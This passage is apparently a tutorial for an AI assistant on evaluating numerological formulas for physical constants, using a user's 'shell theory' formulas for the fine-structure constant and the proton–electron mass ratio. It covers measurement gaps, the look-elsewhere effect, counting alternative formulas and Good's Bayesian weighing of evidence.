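where r₀ is c/ω₀. Shemi-zadeh takes Ω_Λ to be between 0.5 and 0.8, so the last term is between −0.09 and 0.14. Once the logarithm of ω₀/H₀ is near 137, the one with Λ has to be near 137 too. The choice of ω₀ matters as well. It is the standard Planck frequency multiplied by √α/2, and without that factor the logarithm would be about 140.

The assistant shouldn't dismiss every recurrence on these grounds. Physicists have obtained α from the magnetism of the electron and from the electrical resistance of thin semiconductor layers in strong magnetic fields at about one degree above absolute zero. According to NIST's *The fine-structure constant and quantum Hall effect*, the results differed by 29 parts in a billion, with an uncertainty of 24 parts in a billion. These experiments could have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence for the theory that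 connects them.

The shell theory passes this check too, because neither α nor the mass ratio enters the definition of the other. The π they share comes from the user's formulas, not from the measurements.

### At what energy?

NIST attributes the rise of α with energy, from about 1/137 to about 1/128 near the masses of the W and Z bosons, to screening. Short-lived pairs of virtual particles surround every electron. The positive ones move towards the electron and the negative ones move away, which hides part of the electron's charge from a distance. Particles that collide at high energy come close enough to pass through part of this screen. NIST concludes that 1/137 is "not unique or especially fundamental".

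If the user doesn't name an energy, the formula can match any value in a range. A formula that gave 1/α = 132 would be correct at some energy between the two extremes, and its author could choose that energy afterwards. At high energies the user must also state a renormalisation scheme, the set of rules used to define masses and couplings in quantum theory. De Blas, Dittmaier and Kogler (2026) explain in *Electroweak Model and Constraints on New Physics*, part of the Particle Data Group's review, that the physical meaning of these quantities depends on the scheme.

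The formula 4π³ + π² + π comes close only to the low-energy value, and it would be odd for a simple law to appear at low energy. Gross points out that even a theory with a single coupling for all the forces would give that coupling's value at an energy somewhere between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ GeV, whereas the W boson's mass corresponds to about 81 GeV. Deriving the familiar α from that value would take a long series of further calculations.

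The user also can't blame the formula's error on the choice of energy. The formula's value for 1/α is already above the low-energy measurement, and 1/α falls as the energy rises, so the disagreement is worse at higher energies. The mass ratio involves no such choice, because it compares the masses of a free proton and a free electron.

### Does the formula agree with measurement?

The assistant now subtracts the measured value from the formula's value and divides by sigma. With NIST's current values, the calculation for α is

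137.036303776 − 137.035999177 = 0.000304599

0.000304599 / 0.000000021 ≈ 14,500 sigma

and for the mass ratio it is

1836.118109 − 1836.152673 = −0.034565

0.034565 / 0.000000032 ≈ 1,080,000 sigma

Both formulas are wrong as exact laws. The user can still truthfully say that the formula for α matches the measured value to within about two parts in a million, but the measurement is thousands of times more precise than that. When Wyler's formula was news, Physics Today's *A mathematician’s version of the fine‐structure constant* (1971) compared the measurement's accuracy at the time to the thickness of a sheet of paper against the length of a football field. On that scale, the shell theory is off by one and a half sheets, and the uncertainty in today's measurement is about one ten-thousandth of a sheet.

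Both formulas would once have passed this check. Lenz compared 6π⁵ with a measurement of 1836.12 ± 0.05, published the year before his note, and the two agreed to within a twentieth of a sigma. He claimed only that the coincidence might be of interest. The measurement was sound, since today's value is inside its error range, but it was too coarse to distinguish 6π⁵ from any other number between about 1836.07 and 1836.17. The table compares both formulas with successive measurements. Its 1973 values are calculated from the changes that Cohen and Taylor list.

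| Year of value | Measured 1/α | Gap from 4π³ + π² + π | Measured m_p/m_e | Gap from 6π⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | – | – | 1836.12(5) | 0.04 sigma |
| 1969 | 137.03602(21) | 1.4 sigma | – | – |
| 1973 | 137.03604(11) | 2.4 sigma | 1836.1515(7) | 48 sigma |
| 1986 | 137.0359895(61) | 52 sigma | 1836.152701(37) | 935 sigma |
| 2022 | 137.035999177(21) | 14,500 sigma | 1836.152673426(32) | 1,080,000 sigma |

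The gap for α has hardly changed in absolute terms, from 0.00028 in 1969 to 0.00030 now, while sigma has shrunk. If the formula were exactly right, the gap would have shrunk too.

Experimenters are sometimes wrong. Cohen and Taylor report that the 1986 revision moved the recommended mass of the electron by about three times its stated uncertainty, because the 1973 revision had left out two measurements that seemed not to fit. An error of that size could explain why a formula misses by 3 sigma, but not why this one misses by 14,500. Even if the true uncertainty of α were a hundred times the stated one, the formula would miss by 145 sigma.

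An assistant that searches the literature may still find a paper that appears to support the formula. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand used 4π³ + π² + π = 1/α to test whether their program could rediscover a known relation, and it did. For that test they set the uncertainty of 1/α to 0.001, almost 50,000 times the real figure. They disclose this and had a practical reason for it, since very precise inputs can make the search unstable. But the test only evaluates the program, so its success doesn't support the formula.

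When a formula contains measured quantities on both sides, the assistant has to account for the uncertainty in all of them. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand's other test relation sets the Higgs boson's mass equal to the square root of the product of the Z boson and top quark masses. The relation missed by 0.310 in their units, and the program rejected it because the Higgs mass had an uncertainty of only 0.149. When the top quark mass's uncertainty is also included, the gap is only about 1.5 sigma, so the data don't rule the relation out.

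### What to run in code

The assistant should calculate sigma in code, using values it has just downloaded from NIST. An arithmetic slip of 0.0003 would erase the whole gap for α. Remembered constants are also risky, because the previous recommended value of 1/α, 137.035999084(21) from 2018, is more than 4 sigma from the current one. Using the old value wouldn't change the verdict on the shell theory, but it could reverse the verdict on a formula that fits to ten digits.

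Code is also the safer way to convert units and to look for circular definitions. A computer algebra program can replace each quantity with its definition and show whether everything cancels. *The effective fine structure constant and other SM running couplings* (Jegerlehner, 2026) describes software the assistant can use to calculate α at a particular energy. A June 2026 update to the software changed how it handles some of the experimental data, so a remembered value may be out of date. The assistant can rely on general knowledge to recognise that α varies with energy or that a temperature scale is arbitrary. It should give the user the code and the inputs so that the user can rerun the subtraction instead of having to trust the assistant's result.

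### "It's only a first approximation"

The user's best reply is that the formulas are approximate laws and a fuller theory will supply small corrections. Many good theories began as approximations. Eddington gave the same reply when his 136 turned out to be too low. Gross quotes him as expecting that "the remaining 1/137 will not be long in turning up".

The electron's magnetism shows what a successful correction looks like. Paul Dirac's theory gives its strength, in suitable units, as exactly 2, but the measured value is 2.002319. In the late 1940s Julian Schwinger calculated that the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field multiplies Dirac's 2 by 1 + α/2π. The result is 2.002323, which leaves only about a six-hundredth of the original error. Schwinger had no number in the theory to adjust. The same correction works for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, whose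 measured value is 2.002332.

For the reply to work, the user has to specify the size of the correction and its cause in the shells without using the measured value. The formula for 1/α gives a result that is too high by 2.2 parts per million, and 6π⁵ is too low by 18.8 parts per million. One rule should correct both, or the theory has gained another free choice for each number.

Finding a correction without these limits is easy. Subtracting α/24 from 4π³ + π² + π gives 137.03599972 and cuts the gap from 14,500 sigma to 26. The 24 comes from dividing α by the original gap, which gives 23.96, and rounding, so it has nothing to do with shells. Shemi-zadeh does something similar with the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe. The formula gives 2.722 kelvin and the measured value is 2.726. Shemi-zadeh multiplies the formula by 1 + a₁α and gets a₁ = 1/5 by comparing the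 formula with the measurement, so the resulting agreement is no evidence for the correction.

The reply also creates a problem for the user. Corrections in electromagnetism are often around α/2π, or a tenth of a percent. If the shell theory has corrections of that size, there was no reason to expect its uncorrected formula to come within two parts in a million, and most of the accuracy that impressed the user is luck. If its corrections are much smaller, the user needs to explain why. I. J. Good gave approximate laws partial credit by "smudging" a hypothesis so that it predicts a narrow range instead of a single value. The assistant can do the same and treat 4π³ + π² + π as a formula that is good to two parts in a million. How impressive that is depends on how many other formulas would have come as close.

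## Counting the formulas that could have matched

If someone tries only one formula and it lands within 2.2 parts per million of 1/α, they were either very lucky or found something, but someone who tries a million formulas should expect to get about that close by chance.

### The chance of at least one match

Suppose no law lies behind the match, and each formula has a probability p of coming as close to the measured value as the user's did. Each one then misses with probability 1 − p. If N formulas are independent of one another, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so

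chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each formula has a probability p = 1/1,000 of matching by chance, the probability of at least one match is 9.5 percent with a hundred formulas, 63 percent with a thousand, and 99.3 percent with five thousand.

Formulas in a real search are rarely independent, because many are variants of one another. The Bonferroni bound gets around this. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

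chance of at least one match ≤ N × p

however the formulas are related. To keep the risk of a false match below 5 percent, a searcher has to demand a p below 0.05/N. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, point out that this is too strict when the tries overlap. If someone writes the same formula in a hundred ways, there has really been one try, but the bound multiplies p by 100. The product N × p is also the expected number of matches, which is the easiest figure to work with when counting formulas.

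### The look-elsewhere effect in particle physics

Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for new particles. For example, they measure the combined mass of photon pairs from many collisions and plot the number of pairs at each mass. A new particle that decays into two photons would add a bump to this curve at the particle's mass. If theory hasn't predicted where the bump should be, physicists search the whole curve. Because of what they call the look-elsewhere effect, they are more likely to find a random bump the more of the curve they search.

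Physicists therefore give two probabilities for a bump. The local probability is the chance of a random bump at least that large at that mass. The global probability is the chance of such a bump anywhere in the range they searched. The trial factor is the global probability divided by the local one. They usually convert both probabilities into sigma, where 3 sigma means about 1 chance in 740 and 5 sigma about 1 in 3.5 million.

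The sure way to find a trial factor is to simulate the experiment many times with no new particle in it and see how often a bump as big as the real one turns up anywhere. For a 5-sigma bump this takes around ten million simulations. Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a shortcut that needs only about a hundred. For the simplest kind of search, their result is

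trial factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) × R × Z

where R is the effective number of independent regions in the range and Z is the local significance in sigma. In their example R is 5.58, so a 4-sigma bump has a trial factor of about 29. It is larger than R because the searcher also shifts the mass within each region to wherever the bump is tallest. A person who tunes a coefficient until a formula fits gains the same kind of advantage.

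In data from 2015, ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, both found more photon pairs than expected with a mass near 750 GeV. ATLAS reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), which fell to 2.1 sigma once the team allowed for having searched masses from 200 to 2,000 GeV and a range of widths. CMS reported about 3.4 sigma locally in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016). *What Makes A Discovery?* (Hooper, 2023) gives the corresponding probabilities, which rise from 0.00005 locally to 0.018 globally for ATLAS, a trial factor of about 360, and from 0.0003 to 0.055 for CMS.

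Hooper then treats the ATLAS bump as a confirmation of the CMS one and multiplies 0.0003 by 0.018 to get 5 in a million. But he knew nobody who was 99.9995 percent sure of a new particle, and even the most enthusiastic physicists put the chance at about 50 percent. He thinks this is because physicists have run many thousands of different searches at the collider. Multiplying by 10,000 to allow for those searches raises the chance of a coincidence like this to about 5 percent.

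The 750 GeV bump was a coincidence. Physicists had posted some 500 papers trying to explain it by August 2016, when *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) reported that it had disappeared. ATLAS found no excess near 750 GeV in its 2016 data, and an improved calibration cut the 2015 bump to 3.3 sigma. The largest bump in the combined data had a local significance of 2.6 sigma. Its global significance was zero, according to *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states* (2017), because data with no new particle in them typically contain a larger bump somewhere. CMS also found no excess near 750 GeV in its new data, where the largest bump was near 620 GeV. *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV* (2016) gives that bump a global significance below 1 sigma.

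Hooper's factor of 10,000 is a guess, and nobody could estimate it much better. Grosso and colleagues explain that "elsewhere" can mean one graph, a whole programme of searches or everything a laboratory does, so the same 3-sigma bump can be noteworthy to a graduate student and unremarkable to the head of the experiment. The usual 5-sigma threshold for a discovery partly makes up for the searches that nobody counts. Grosso and colleagues trace this argument to Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated in 1968 that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce several 4-sigma bumps a year, but a 5-sigma bump only about once in 35 years.

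The look-elsewhere correction applies to claims of a match but not to claims of a failure. A physicist who rules out a particle at one mass needs no trial factor, because the other masses don't affect that test. The shell theory's formula for α misses the measured value by 14,500 sigma no matter how many formulas the user tried. The count matters if the user falls back on claiming that the formula is a remarkably good approximation.

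### How many numbers a few symbols can reach

Amir and colleagues estimated how surprising Lenz's 6π⁵ should be. They allowed 14 mathematical constants: the whole numbers from 1 to 9, π, e, the golden ratio, its reciprocal, and Euler's constant (0.577...). They also allowed seven operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, roots and logarithms. Each expression combines two constants with one operation, then combines the result with a third constant. That makes 14³ × 7² = 134,456 expressions, or about 10^5.1.

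They then checked what share of all numbers with a given number of digits these expressions reproduce. The expressions match every one- and two-digit number and about 86 percent of three-digit numbers, but only 1.2 percent of five-digit numbers such as 1836.1, partly because many expressions give the same value and only about 2,000 of them fall between 1,000 and 10,000. Amir and colleagues conclude that Lenz's note should surprise us "at least mildly" but that a simple expression for a three- or four-digit constant is nothing to get excited about.

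The 1.2 percent depends heavily on which constants are allowed. When Amir and colleagues added other constants that mathematicians have named, the coverage of five-digit numbers rose to 42 percent. Coverage also rises quickly as expressions get longer. The formula for 1/α starts with 4 and takes five operations: multiply by π, add 1, multiply by π, add 1 and multiply by π. With the original 14 constants and seven kinds of operation, there are 14⁶ × 7⁵, or about 130 billion, five-operation expressions. Even if only one in 100,000 gave a distinct value between 100 and 1,000, we would expect about two to come as close to 1/α as the user's formula.

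A loose tolerance has a similar effect. The physicist Greulich proposed that the masses of elementary particles are whole-number multiples of one basic unit, to within 1 percent. One percent of 48 units is almost half a unit, so nearly any mass in that region lies close enough to a whole number. *Comment on "Calculation of the Masses of All Fundamental Elementary Particles"* (2011) calculates that a random mass between 3 and 48 units has a 51 percent chance of fitting, and that exactly seven particles out of ten would fit about 13 percent of the time. The fairer figure is the chance of seven or more fitting, which is about 19 percent.

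Authors can also count the alternatives to their own formulas. *GoldenFloat* (2026), which proposes computer number formats based on the golden ratio, reports a search through 80,000 ratios. The golden ratio's inverse square satisfied the design rule, but so did 82 other ratios, so the paper calls the match "real but not probative". The paper also miscalculates a probability. With its expected number of 83 matches, the chance of 83 or more is about half, but it gives 0.7 percent. The count of 82 other matches supports the paper's conclusion without this calculation.

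### A search that kept its matches

Chekanov and Kjellerstrand used genetic programming to search for formulas by computer. Each run had one target constant and one or two other constants from which to build formulas. The program began with 1,000 random expressions built from those other constants and whole numbers from 1 to 10, using arithmetic, square roots, small powers, exponentials and logarithms. It kept the expressions that came closest to the target, recombined pieces of them, made random changes and repeated the process. An expression counted as a solution if its value fell within the target's uncertainty.

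Their 3,249 distinct runs took about 15,000 hours of processor time and produced about 530,000 relations. They write that most of these, "if not all, are likely coincidental". Among the simplest relations, they found no constant or function that kept recurring, and the whole numbers from 1 to 10 appeared about equally often. They still hope a few of the relations will be useful to theorists.

The simplest relations show how chance matches arise. Physicists know the quark-mixing angle δ only as 1.147 ± 0.026, and it is the target in six of the eight simplest relations. One is δ = π − 2 = 1.1416, and another is δ = ln π = 1.1447. Both fit the measurement, but at most one can be exactly right. At the next level of complexity, 39 of the 84 relations listed are for δ, and 18 of those are the same formula, 1 plus the rescaled muon mass, with the 1 written as some constant divided by itself. The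 figure of 530,000 therefore overstates how many different relations the program found.

A motivated reader could build something like the shell theory from this output. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand list a relation in which the bottom quark's mass is π²/3 times the charm quark's, and another in which the top quark's mass is π(π + 10) times the bottom quark's. Someone who saw only these two and δ = π − 2 might conclude that π governs the quarks, but many relations in the full list don't include π.

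The user's own formula for 1/α passed the program's validation test only because of the inflated uncertainty. It is much older than this search, and the paper traces it to "A new pastime", a 1971 letter by Ralph Roskies and Asher Peres.

For a long list like this, controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false items among those a searcher selects, can be more useful than Bonferroni's correction. To do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the searcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than its position in the list times 0.05/N, and keeps that one and all those before it. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search with 50 categories, ten of which contained a real signal. On average, Bonferroni's correction detected 3.4 of the ten and Benjamini–Hochberg detected 4.9, with about 4 percent of its selections false.

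Controlling the false discovery rate is a sensible way to choose which of many relations deserve further work, but it doesn't suit judging whether one user's formula is a real match. It is also no more lenient than Bonferroni's standard if none of the relations is real, because then every selection is false and the only way to keep the rate down is to select almost nothing.

### The shell theory's count

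The formula 4π³ + π² + π belongs to the family

aπ³ + bπ² + cπ

with a, b and c between 0 and 9, which has 1,000 members. For each of the 100 choices of b and c, raising a by one adds π³, or about 31. Near 137 there are therefore about 100/31, or 3.2, formulas per unit on average. A formula that does at least as well as the user's has to fall within 0.000305 of the measured value on either side, a window 0.00061 wide, so

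expected matches = 3.2 × 0.00061 ≈ 0.002

A direct count supports the figure of 3.2 per unit. Six members of the family lie within 1 of the measured value, a range 2 units wide, which gives three per unit. The next closest formula after the user's, 2π³ + 6π² + 5π, equals 136.938, and its error is about 320 times as large.

So if the user had chosen this family and this constant in advance, the match would have had a 1 in 500 chance. On the same terms, the mass ratio match is even less likely, because formulas of the form aπⁿ, with a from 1 to 9, come within 19 parts per million of a given number with a probability of about 0.0003. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 1 in 1.7 million, which the user may well offer as proof.

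It has the same weakness as the 5 in a million for the 750 GeV bump. The user had no reason to choose these families in advance, and the two formulas don't belong to the same one. The first family can't reach 1,836, since its largest member is about 396. The user could also have used e, the golden ratio or √2 in place of π, or picked other powers, or divided by a whole number. Allowing for 25 families of about this size seems modest.

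The user could have started from other constants too. Chekanov and Kjellerstrand's table has 18 measured ones, and the proton-to-electron and neutron-to-proton mass ratios bring the total to 20. Many of the 18 are too poorly measured for a match to two parts in a million to mean anything. But NIST lists more than 20 ratios of masses and magnetic moments that are precise enough, so 20 is a reasonable number of targets. If each pairing of a family with a constant offers about the same chance,

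expected matches = 0.002 × 25 × 20 ≈ 1

In physicists' terms, the local probability is 0.002 and the trial factor is 500, so the chance of at least one match this good is about 63 percent. The same search should also produce about eight matches as close as 6π⁵, so a theory with one match of each kind has done no better than chance.

### When nobody recorded the search

The user may object that there was no search. Suppose the user subtracted 4π³, which is 124.03, from 137.04 and recognised the remainder, 13.01, as π² + π. That took one attempt, and the user remembers it honestly.

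But the next step depended on the remainder. If it had been 12.57, the user would have written 4π, and if it had been 10.19, π² + 1/π. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. An analyst who makes only one comparison can still have a multiple-comparisons problem, because other data would have led to another comparison. The count has to include every formula the user would have accepted, even those the user never wrote down.

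Professional physicists have this problem too. In 2021 a group claimed evidence for a new particle with a mass near 151 GeV and multiplied its local probability by a trial factor of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) computed a factor of about 12 for the range of masses alone. The comment adds that a full correction would cover every test the group would have made if the data had been different. That part could not be calculated because the group's plan of analysis was unknown.

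An assistant can ask the user which constants they looked at before α, whether a formula with e or a minus sign would have counted, and what happened to the attempts that failed. The answers won't give an exact N, but they can show whether it is closer to ten or to ten thousand.

The problem is worse if an AI assistant did the searching, because the user sees a single formula and doesn't know there were others. Suppose the user asked for a formula that gives 1/α in terms of π, and the assistant ran a program that evaluated a million distinct expressions and displayed the best. If their values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1,000, we should expect 0.64 of them to match at least as closely as the shell theory's formula, or about six if the program evaluated ten million.

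In this case, though, the program can record the count. An assistant that runs a search should report how many expressions it tried, for which constants, and how many did as well as the one it shows. The total should include every method it tried and any searching it did later in the conversation. When a user brings a formula that another assistant produced, it is worth asking for the log of that search. Even a complete log doesn't cover other people's searches. Many people may be running them, and those who find nothing have no theory to bring.

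Decoys can replace part of the count. Grosso and colleagues recount how G. Lynch, a particle physicist, wrote a program called GAME that hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones with no particle in them. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated graphs as significant and dismissed his own. An assistant can do much the same with numbers by picking 1,000 random values near 137, running the same search on each, and counting how many get a formula as short and as close as the user's. For the single family aπ³ + bπ² + cπ, about two of the 1,000 values should get one. This method accounts for duplicates and overlaps automatically, but someone must still decide which formulas to include.

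### Description length

If nobody knows how many formulas the user considered, we can roughly estimate how many they could have considered from the formula's length. Odrzywolek (2020), in *Criteria for the numerical constant recognition*, imagines someone who secretly presses a sequence of buttons on a scientific calculator and shows only the result, and asks when we can work out which buttons they pressed. A number's description length on that calculator is the length of the shortest sequence that produces it. Each extra press multiplies the number of possible sequences, so a long formula has a huge number of alternatives of the same length.

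Odrzywolek lists formulas in order of length, treats matches as a random process, and asks whether the formula is a compressed version of the digits. These three approaches give nearly the same limit on how many distinct formulas a searcher should test, which is 1 divided by the relative error. Beyond that, a random match becomes close to certain.

The user's 1/α has a relative error of 2.2 parts per million, which puts the limit at about 450,000 formulas. The search above already exceeds that limit, because 25 families of 1,000 formulas and 20 constants give 500,000 pairings of a formula with a constant.

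The compression test gives a clearer result. One of Odrzywolek's calculators has ten buttons (π, e, the imaginary unit i, −1, 2, 1/2, logarithm, plus, times and power), so each press carries as much information as one decimal digit. A straightforward way to enter 4π³ + π² + π takes 13 presses, but the formula reproduces fewer than six digits of 1/α. It is longer than the digits it reproduces, so it compresses nothing. The test can be applied without knowing what the user tried.

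### "Any count is arbitrary"

The user can reply that all these numbers depend on the counter's choices, such as using 25 families instead of three, or a calculator with those ten buttons. The objection is correct, and *Numerical search for a fundamental theory* provides an example. Vanchurin noticed that 2/(1 + π) matches the Weinberg angle, a constant of the electroweak theory, which he took to be 0.4829. To see whether this was unusual, he compared the complexity of the match with that of 300 neighbouring intervals. When he allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, 1.7 percent of the intervals had an expression as simple. Adding the square root raised this to 4.7 percent. For another constant, the strength of the weak force, adding the square root made √π/e available, which turned an ordinary result into a 2 percent one.

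Odrzywolek's measure depends on the calculator in the same way. A calculator with only three buttons can still produce every formula of this type, but some expressions that people find simple become surprisingly long.

But the count is uncertain because of the same freedom the user had when looking for a formula. Carter (1967), in *The Significance of Numerical Coincidences in Nature*, says that some coincidences may be expected in any set of arbitrary numbers, and that factors such as π/2 can always make one look precise. A user who rejects every count has no basis for saying that the match is too good to be chance, because that claim also depends on how many formulas could have matched.

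In practice, the assistant can calculate the result for several counts, from the most favourable to the user to the least, and see whether the conclusion changes.

| Formulas and constants included | Expected matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c from 0 to 4, α only | 0.0005 | 1 in 2,000 |
| a, b and c from 0 to 9, α only | 0.002 | 1 in 500 |
| a, b and c from −9 to 9, α only | 0.007 | 1 in 140 |
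| 25 families with digits 0 to 9, α only | 0.05 | 5% |
| 25 families with digits 0 to 9, 20 constants | 1 | 63% |
| 25 families with digits −9 to 9, 20 constants | 3.5 | 97% |

From the top row to the bottom, a chance match goes from rare to nearly certain. The top row is hard to defend, since the only reason to stop at 4 is that the user's formula contains a 4. The lower rows are closer to what someone looking for patterns does, but they depend on a guess about the number of families. The assistant can tell the user that the match is at best a 1-in-2,000 coincidence and more likely an unremarkable one. Even a 1-in-2,000 coincidence can happen, and its rarity still has to be weighed against the prior odds.

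The choice of count would have mattered much less if the match had been better. If 4π³ + π² + π had agreed with the measured 1/α to within one sigma, every expected number in the table would be about 14,500 times smaller, and even the bottom row would give a chance of only 1 in 4,000. A sceptic would then have to argue that the search was thousands of times larger than any in the table, which is plausible only if a computer did the searching.

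## Weighing a match against its prior odds

A match that chance would produce once in 2,000 tries may still be a coincidence, because real laws of the same kind may be rarer than that. To compare the two possibilities, the assistant needs figures for the strength of the evidence and for the prior odds, both of which Good tried to supply.

### Good's questions and his rule

Good asks eight questions about a formula: (a) Was it consistent with experiment when its author published it? (b) Is it consistent with the latest results? (c) Has its accuracy improved or worsened since publication? (d) To how many significant digits is it correct? (e) How complex is it? (f) How probable was it before anyone looked at the data? (g) If it still fits, is it likely to keep fitting? (h) Does it belong to a set of similar formulas?

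For the first two he calculates what he calls the "sigmage" (it rhymes with porridge):

s = |x − y| / √(σ² + τ² − 2ρστ)

Here x and y are the two sides of the formula, σ and τ are their standard uncertainties, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one side is purely mathematical, like 6π⁵, s is the gap between the two sides in units of the other side's standard uncertainty.

For question (d) he uses the number of correct significant digits, or n.c.s.d., which need not be a whole number. It is roughly the number of powers of ten in the accuracy, so a formula good to one part in 100,000 has an n.c.s.d. of 5. Measurement uncertainty counts as part of the gap, so a poor measurement can't make a formula look accurate. The two quantities combine in a rule of thumb:

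weight of evidence = n.c.s.d. − 0.217 × (s² − 1) bans

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, measured in bans, and each ban multiplies the odds by ten. A formula with prior odds of 1 to 10,000 that gains 5 bans ends at 10 to 1 in its favour. Each correct digit adds one ban because a random number would get that digit right one time in ten. A second term, from the bell curve of measurement errors, adds 0.2 bans for a perfect fit and nothing for a miss of one sigma, but subtracts 1.7 bans at 3 sigma and more than 21 at 10 sigma.

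The prior odds are harder. Good defines the complexity of a formula as minus the logarithm of its prior probability, so a complexity of 4 means 1 chance in 10,000. To estimate it, he counted the whole numbers, π and simple operations in two articles on particle physics, then ranked them, mostly by his own judgement. The number 2 comes first, 6 is sixth, raising to a power is seventh, π is ninth and 5 is thirteenth. An item of rank r gets the probability

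p = 2 / ((r + 1)(r + 2))

which is 1/55 for π. For Lenz's 6π⁵ he multiplies the probabilities of its four ingredients and adjusts the result, mainly because even a rough measurement would have told us that the ratio is somewhere near 1,836. The complexity comes to 3.8, a prior of about 1 in 6,300.

In 1951 Lenz's formula agreed almost perfectly with a measurement precise to about one part in 37,000. The formula scores 4.8 bans under the rule, which makes the odds about 9 to 1 in favour. Good also judges that it was better than an even bet when Lenz proposed it, although it turned out to be wrong as an exact law.

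### The neutron and the proton

Good took more trouble over the physics of his own formula for the neutron–proton mass difference:

(m_n − m_p) / m_p = 136α′ / 720

where m_n is the neutron's mass and α′ is a slightly larger relative of α. In Bohr's model of hydrogen, α is the speed of the electron in its lowest orbit divided by the speed of light. Good replaced this ratio with the corresponding rapidity, a measure of speed that simply adds up in special relativity. That changes 137.0360 to 137.0336.

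He built the prior from separate judgements:

- a factor of 1/3 for dividing by the proton's mass when the neutron's mass or the average would have done about as well
- between 1/10 and 1/4 that 136 is a fundamental number, as Eddington had thought
- between 1/20 and 1/10 that the denominator is a whole number for some unknown reason
- between 1/20 and 1/5 that this whole number is 720, given that it lies between 600 and 800

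The product lies between 1/12,000 and 1/600. He divided by another 3 for using α′ in place of α, which left 1/36,000 to 1/1,800.

At the time, the formula's value divided by the measured one was 0.9999981, with an uncertainty of 0.0000044. An exact law would make the true ratio 1, whereas under the alternative it could have been any number. The Bayes factor is the height of the bell curve at the observed gap of 0.43 sigma:

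e^(−0.43² / 2) / (0.0000044 × √(2π)) ≈ 83,000

The rule of thumb would have given about 240,000, which overstates the evidence for the formula by a factor of about three. Multiplying 83,000 by the two prior odds gives posterior odds of about 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in favour.

NIST now lists the neutron-to-proton mass ratio as 1.00137841946(40), about 15 sigma from the formula's value. By the rule, this is about 46 bans of evidence against the formula being exact, and no prior Good considered is high enough to outweigh it.

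The measurement Good used was sound. Today's value lies within 0.6 sigma of it, and the uncertainty has shrunk by a factor of 15. His Bayes factor was also correct for the two hypotheses he compared. The mistake was probably in his prior, which he did not lower to allow for the chance that one of his premises was false. He put α in the formula because he believed that the mass difference depends only on electromagnetic forces. Physicists now attribute the difference mainly to the neutron having a down quark where the proton has a lighter up quark. Good's own appendix lists the down quark as about 4 MeV heavier than the up quark (the proton's mass is 938 MeV). That is more than three times the whole neutron–proton difference of 1.29 MeV. A difference that depends on quark masses has no obvious reason to be a simple multiple of α.

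The prior was also generous about the choice of numbers. The fraction 136/720 equals 17/90, and Good tested whether the measured value was unusually close to a simple fraction. The p-value was between 0.078 and 0.098, which he called unimpressive. "To be impressed", he wrote, we must write the fraction in a more interesting way, such as 136/6!. But he had several reasons for liking 720: it is 6!, it has more factors than any smaller number, and it is the product of two of Eddington's integers. With so many ways to count as interesting, other numbers could have qualified too.

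The original version, with plain α, was 4.5 sigma from the newest measurement, while the version with α′ was within half a sigma. A factor of 3 is a small deduction for switching to α′, since the switch turned a failure into a success. An assistant can't tell from the chapter how many other variants Good would have accepted, but it can ask a user how many they would have accepted.

He guarded against a different trap, which he called the one-plus exaggeration. Comparing the full mass ratios, 1.0013784134 and 1.001378416, makes the formula look accurate to about one part in 100 million. But the digits before the 378 are there because the two particles have nearly the same mass. Subtracting 1 from both ratios leaves an accuracy of about one part in 160,000.

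### What a smudged formula still allows

Smudging a formula means claiming only that it is a very good approximation, for some unknown physical reason. Good recommends smudging because people who reject every inexact rule may throw away one that points towards the truth, as Prout's did.

The 15-sigma gap doesn't refute the smudged version of the neutron formula. The formula is off by only 4.5 parts in a million, which is better than the accuracy Good could vouch for in 1989. So the answer to his question (b) is no, and the answer to (c) is that the known accuracy has slightly improved.

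But a claim that a formula holds only approximately can't fail unless its author says how far off the formula may be. The assistant can then use that tolerance in the rule in place of the measurement's sigma. For the neutron formula, a tolerance of five parts in a million would give about 5 bans of evidence. A tolerance of a tenth of a percent would give only about 3, because many more values would have counted as a success. The extra 2 bans don't count if someone chose the narrower tolerance after seeing the gap. The tolerance should come from an estimate of the effects that the formula leaves out, and nobody has one for the neutron formula. The approximate version could still be true, but now that the electromagnetic premise is gone, there is little reason to believe it.

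### The shell theory's posterior odds

Neither of the user's formulas can be an exact law. The rule gives about 46 million bans against the formula for α and 250 billion against 6π⁵. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, since real errors don't follow the bell curve that far out, but both formulas miss the measured values by much too large a margin for that to change the verdict.

For the smudged versions, the assistant needs a complexity for 4π³ + π² + π. Good designed his ranks for products, so to extend them to a sum, the assistant must decide how to count the repeated π. If it counts π once and adds nothing for the plus signs, the complexity is about 3.6. If it counts all three occurrences, the complexity is 7.1, and the prior is 3,000 times smaller. The higher figure is more reasonable, because if repeats added no complexity, a user could keep adding and subtracting π and π² to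 improve the fit without lowering the prior.

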